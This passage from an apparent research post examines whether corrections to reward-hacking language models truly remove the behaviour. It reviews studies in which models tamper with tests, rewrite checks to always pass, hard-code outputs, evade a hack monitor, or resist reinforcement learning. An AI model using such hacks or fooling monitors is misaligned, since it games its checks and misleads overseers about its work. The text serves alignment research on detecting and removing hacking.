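A correction that pushes hacking below the baseline's rate can therefore look like removal under reinforcement learning and like suppression under supervised training. Suppose the correction left most of what produced the hack in place, so that the same training signal moves the corrected model's log-odds three times as far as the baseline's. But it also cut the hacking rate to 0.01%, while the never-trained baseline hacks on 1% of problems. Dividing the corrected model's times by three gives these results:

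| Training | Baseline, from 1% | Corrected model, from 0.01% | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.6 | 3.4 | 0.39 |
| Plain policy gradient | 108 | 3,339 | −30 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 19.7 | 66.7 | −2.4 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 33 | 865 | −25 |

Starting from the same weights, the corrected model relearns faster than the baseline learns when both are trained on examples, but takes between 3 and 31 times as long when both are trained with rewards. A reward-based run of ordinary length might end before the corrected model hacks at all.

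The error can go the other way if the correction leaves the model hacking more often than the baseline does. Suppose the two models learn equally fast, but the corrected model starts at a hacking rate of 1% and the baseline at 0.09%. The corrected model's savings would be 0.90 under plain policy gradient and 0.30 under supervised training, even though its only advantage is its higher starting rate.

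Counting hacks in sampled answers may not show how rare they are. If a tester sees none in 1,000 answers, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or it could be 0.001%. Under plain policy gradient, relearning would take about 300 times longer at the lower rate. The probability that the corrected model assigns to hacks saved before the correction is a better guide. The hack rate can also depend on the prompt, as it did in *Countdown-Code*.

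The two methods can give more different results when a model deliberately avoids rewarded actions. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to do this can resist reinforcement learning but quickly recover the suppressed abilities under supervised training.

How strong the evidence is depends on both the training method and how quickly the behavior returns. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, about one bit of information by Prime Intellect's estimate, so it can't demonstrate the hack the way an example can. If a corrected model returns to hacking much sooner than a baseline with the same starting rate, it is hard to object that the retraining data taught it the hack. But a slow return under reinforcement learning may mean only that the model rarely tried the hack. Supervised training doesn't depend on the model trying it,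 so a slow return is better evidence of removal, though a fast one may be partly due to the examples.

For a developer who only needs the correction to last through more reinforcement learning, the relevant figure in the table is 865, and the correction meaningfully delays the return of the hacking. But if the model is published, anyone with a set of example hacks can train it on them directly, without waiting for reinforcement learning to find them.

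A tester who wants to know what the model kept can time the search and the learning separately. In the plain policy gradient row, the corrected model spends about 99% of its time raising its hacking rate from 0.01% to 1%. It then needs only 36 units to reach 50%, a third of the baseline's 108. This head start does not show in the total time. If the model never reaches 1% by itself, the tester can train both models on examples until each hacks at that rate, record how many examples each one needed, and then switch to the flawed grader.

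## Whether corrected reward hackers pick up their hacks faster

Nobody appears to have published a complete relearning test for reward hacking. In the closest experiment, a model first started hacking after 164 training steps, and after correction it started again in 22. The earlier hacking probably accounts for a good part of that difference, but nobody can yet say how much, because the experiment had no matched model that had never hacked. The other relevant studies are less complete. In some, the model is never corrected, and in others it isn't retrained afterward.

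### From 164 steps to 22

The 22-step result comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems with an incomplete set of tests. The model could pass these tests dishonestly by returning an object that counts as equal to any other, exiting the program early, or tampering with the tests' configuration file. The researchers counted hacking as established once it reached 25% of answers in two evaluations in a row.

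At about step 180, they copied the model and switched the copy to a complete set of tests, which cut its hacking from 40% to 3% over 80 steps. They then brought back the incomplete tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps. On Ebbinghaus's scale, the savings are (164 − 22) / 164 = 0.87.

Like Ebbinghaus, though, the researchers compared relearning with the learner's own first attempt. The copy had already had about 260 steps of reinforcement learning on contest problems when the incomplete tests came back, and some of what it learned from them would help any model hack. During the first run, the researchers regularly showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them if it was wrong. The model's score crossed a set threshold at about step 27 on the first question, step 47 on the second and step 103 on the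 third. A model trained honestly for 260 steps might have learned to answer the first two questions just as well. In the first run, hacking was established 61 steps after step 103. Counting only those 61 steps would lower the savings to 0.64.

The corrected copy also still hacked on 3% of answers, which gave reinforcement learning many hacks to reinforce, and the original model presumably started lower. Under an idealized formula for GRPO with very large groups, a model that starts at 0.09% takes about 7.5 times as long to reach 25% as an otherwise identical model that starts at 3%. With plain policy gradient, starting at 0.4% instead of 3% would produce the same 7.5-fold difference. The hacking still visible after the correction could therefore, in principle, explain the whole speedup.

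Other data in the same paper partly make up for the missing baseline. The researchers collected 200 checkpoints from before hacking was established. For each one, they recorded the hacking rate and a combined score, which is the share of known hacks that the model recognized as wrong, expected the tests to accept, and could explain. Among checkpoints that hacked on fewer than 5% of answers, those with a high score were hacking on 37% of answers 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

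The corrected copy had a similarly low hacking rate and a combined score of 0.73, and it took 22 steps to reach 25%. It therefore returned to hacking no faster than high-scoring models that had never been corrected. Its return may have been sped up by an understanding of how to exploit the tests, which the model had developed during the first run before it hacked much.

Honest models scored about 0.15, and checkpoints with that score took more than 60 steps to start hacking. If the missing matched model had also scored 0.15, the corrected copy's savings would have been at least (60 − 22) / 60, or 0.63. This is close to the 0.64 above, but both estimates use the same training runs, so their agreement adds little evidence. Both also come from one model and one fairly short correction.

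The researchers did not give the incomplete tests again to the copy that got random rewards from step 180. Doing so could have shown whether the starting rate or the understanding mattered more. This copy's combined score fell toward 0.15, but between 4% and 7% of its answers still looked like hacks, slightly more than the 3% after training with the complete tests. It should relearn hacking at least as fast as the corrected copy if the starting rate determines how soon hacking returns, but much more slowly if the understanding matters more.

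The copies' understanding also applied to more than one loophole. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the third and reached between 49% and 61% of answers within 60 steps. When they closed all three, the combined score stayed at 0.73. Repairing every known loophole may therefore leave a model just as ready to exploit a new one.

### Models that had seen a few hacks

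A model can also have been trained on hacks without having hacked much itself. *Countdown-Code* examines this case with arithmetic puzzles in which the model must reach a target using each of several numbers once. The model returns the puzzle and the test along with its answer, so it can change either one.

The researchers first trained eight open-weight models on these puzzles with reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles.

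They then gave the models supervised training before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every answer that passed the test, including hacks, which made up about 1.2% of the set (roughly 190 answers). The models hardly hacked after this stage. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several models that had previously not hacked were exploiting the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked on 96% of puzzles.

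This study does have a suitable control, though for only one model. The researchers removed the hacks from the worked answers, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and by the end the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The roughly 190 hacks therefore accounted for the difference between the two runs, even though they had hardly changed the model's behavior immediately after supervised training.

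A hacking rate described as near zero can still be high enough to affect how quickly a model relearns to hack. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the supervised stage with Qwen3-8B and measured a hacking rate of 4.7% afterward. At that rate, about a third of groups of eight answers contain at least one hack. The models in *Countdown-Code* may have taken up hacking quickly simply because they still hacked occasionally. A correction that reduced the rate to 0.01% would remove that advantage.

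The researchers also varied the share of hacks among 2,000 supervised examples. A higher share brought hacking on earlier, and in two of the three models it also raised the level at which hacking settled:

| Model | Hacking with 5% hacks in the data | Hacking with 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

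A model that sees more hacks does not necessarily learn to hack more. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, but stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 among 15,599. The many honest answers in the larger set may have acted as a mild correction, but the models probably also got different amounts of training on the two sets.

Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after the supervised stage, and Qwen3-4B's hacking rate stayed below 20% throughout. If someone had taught Llama-3.1-8B to hack by other means, corrected it, and then seen no relapse on these puzzles, the correction would have looked very durable, even though the original model, with no correction, would hardly have hacked on them either.

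How each model learned to hack also seems to have affected which hack it used. After the supervised stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test so that it always passed, as o4-mini had done in some of the examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The larger model may have retained the specific hack from its examples. But the two models also differ in size, and the larger one never hacked without the examples, so it is unclear which hack it would have found on its own.

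None of these models was corrected between the examples and the flawed reward. The researchers tried penalizing hacking during reinforcement learning, which kept it below 20%, but they did not later lift the penalty to see whether the hacking came back. Lifting it, and comparing the result with a model trained on honest answers and then under the same penalty, would come close to a full relearning test.

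### When honest work pays too little

How soon hacking returns can depend on how much reward a model can earn honestly. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave up rewriting their tests and later resumed. Their first fake tests still contained real checks, which the models' own programs failed. The later ones only printed messages. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

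Nobody had trained these models to stop hacking. They switched to honest solutions because their hacks earned too little reward, and the hack they later returned to was better than the one they had dropped. Their return to hacking is therefore poor evidence about memory, but the study shows how strongly the available reward affects when it happens.

When the researchers switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them without hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, went back to hacking. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Each model started every run from the same weights, so differences in what it retained from earlier training can't explain the differences in timing.

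Easier problems can also keep hacking lower for as long as anyone has continued training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that an easier set of coding problems both slowed hacking and made it less common. The researchers extended the runs from 400 steps to 800 to test whether the hacking was only delayed, and the hacking rate barely changed.

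This doesn't conflict with the earlier onset that Deng and colleagues saw when easy problems came first, because hard ones still followed. A corrected model that doesn't hack during 800 steps of easy problems could still start hacking again on hard ones.

However, incentives of this kind don't easily explain the 22-step return. By the end of its correction, the copied model was solving nearly half of its problems honestly, about as many as the original had at its best, around step 100 of the first run. Honest work therefore earned roughly the same reward for both models at those points, but the original then took about 60 steps to start hacking in earnest, while the copy took 22.

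### Retraining from examples

Supervised experiments have come closer to isolating the effect of earlier training, but on misbehavior other than reward hacking. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* trained base models on misaligned answers and then on harmless ones. It then took the checkpoint where misaligned answers were about as common as they had been originally, and trained it on misaligned answers again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the misalignment returned. The same held for experiments with unsafe prompts or the sentiment of film reviews, on several models and with three random seeds.

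The models started the last stage at nearly equal rates, so visible leftovers of the first stage can't explain the difference in speed. Comparing longer and shorter first stages shows that more exposure makes the behavior return faster, but doesn't by itself measure the savings relative to a model with no exposure. The last stage was also supervised.

The researchers propose that two models can misbehave equally often but in different ways, and that this affects how strongly new examples pull on them. In the simplest version of their theory, applied to hacking, the pull grows with the overlap

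Σᵢ *h*ᵢ *p*ᵢ

where *h*ᵢ is the share of the model's hacks that are of kind *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share of that kind among the training examples. Suppose that two models each hack on 1% of problems. One spreads its hacks evenly over ten kinds, while the other, a corrected model, always overwrites run_tests. If every training example overwrites run_tests, the overlap is 0.1 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the examples initially pull ten times as hard on the corrected model. Matching two models' hacking rates may therefore not be enough, and an experimenter should also compare which hacks they use.

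*An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao and colleagues, at first seemed to show the opposite effect. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Five training steps on safe advice (40 examples) removed most of the misalignment from the first round of risky advice. The second round then had little effect, as if the brief correction had made the model resistant to risky advice.

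Both the rapid recovery and the apparent immunity depended on answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They did not compare how fast it learned the risky behavior the first and second times, so their results are not evidence for or against faster relearning. The results do show that a superficial difference in the data can make a correction look faster and more durable than it is.

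Differences in length can also confound relearning tests on reward hacks. A program that hard-codes the expected outputs is often shorter than an honest solution, and one that adds a fake test may be longer. A model corrected with honest programs could therefore learn to change the length of its answers as well as to stop hacking, and retraining on hacks would have to reverse both changes. The experimenter can avoid this by matching the lengths of the honest programs and the hacks, or by including honest programs of many lengths.

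### Replacing hacks before training

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) used supervised training to teach Qwen2.5-14B from 605 examples of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. A judge then scored the model's answers to 150 new tasks that it could game, from 0 for no hacking to 100. The trained model scored 63.5, compared with 20.9 for the original. Replacing a quarter of the hacks with good-faith answers lowered the score by 21 points, to about 21 points above the original. This remaining gap can look like evidence that hacking survives correction.

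But Epifano made the replacement before training, so this model never learned the full set of hacks and then had them corrected. The 454 hacks left in the data could easily explain why the score stayed high. Deleting the same quarter of the hacks without replacing them made almost no difference. It seems that the replacement's effect came from the good-faith answers, and that the 454 remaining examples could teach hacking about as well as the full 605.

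In another experiment, Epifano did correct a model after training it on bad medical advice. Before the correction, the model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of unrelated questions. The rate fell to 2.4% after 107 steps on correct medical answers, and to 14.9% after 107 steps on general conversation. Correct answers to different medical questions worked as well as corrections of the original ones. If this carries over to hacking, a developer could correct a model with honest solutions to new problems, without knowing which problems it had hacked. Epifano did not retrain the corrected models on bad advice, and leaves open whether the correction suppressed the misalignment or removed it.

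### Deleting the neurons that learned to hack

Ward and colleagues tried to confine reward hacking to neurons they could later delete. They added two sets of new neurons to a model and kept the original weights fixed during reinforcement learning. Answers that a monitor flagged as hacks updated only the first set, while all other answers updated both. After training, they deleted the first set. They also trained the second set alone on ordinary coding problems so that the model would still work after the deletion.

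They tested the method on the puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, using the Qwen3-8B model that had already seen o4-mini's hacks. Their monitor recognized only hacks that replaced the test with one that always passes. When they penalized hacking in the usual way with this monitor, the model learned a hack that the monitor missed and used it on about 26% of puzzles. With the new method, the model hacked on up to 38% of puzzles while both sets of neurons were active. After the deletion, it hacked on only 1.6%. Its success rate on a version of the puzzles that it could not hack was then 79%, up from 60% before reinforcement learning.

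The deleted neurons also carried some general tendency to hack. On a different set of coding problems, the model with both sets of neurons hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by writing the expected outputs into its program, a hack it had never practiced on the puzzles. After the deletion, it hacked 9.9% of the time, slightly less than the 11.5% before reinforcement learning.

Ward and colleagues report how often the reduced model hacks, but not how quickly it would learn to hack again. It may relearn quickly, because the method leaves the original weights unchanged, and they still contain whatever the model learned from o4-mini's hacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the flawed reward also turned that same starting model into a heavy hacker. The reduced model might match the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning almost perfectly and still relearn much faster than a model that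 never saw those hacks. Whether the hacking counts as removed depends on which of these two models a tester compares the reduced model with.

Another result suggests that the method can add resistance as well. Ward and colleagues used a supervised version of it to train Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents' work, many of which contained hacks. They then explicitly told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never did, whereas the original model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30%. If the method makes a model less likely to hack than one trained without hacks, it could also slow relearning and hide any remaining head start. But the comparison used only one training run per method.

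These models could still help to calibrate relearning tests, because the experimenter can choose whether to delete the neurons. They would delete the neurons from one copy of a hacking model, and leave them in a second copy but correct it in the ordinary way until it hacked as rarely as the first. Both copies would then train with the flawed reward again. If the second copy returned to hacking much sooner, the test would have revealed a difference that was not visible in the hacking rate. If the two took equally long, a slow return in another corrected model would be weak evidence that its hacking was gone.
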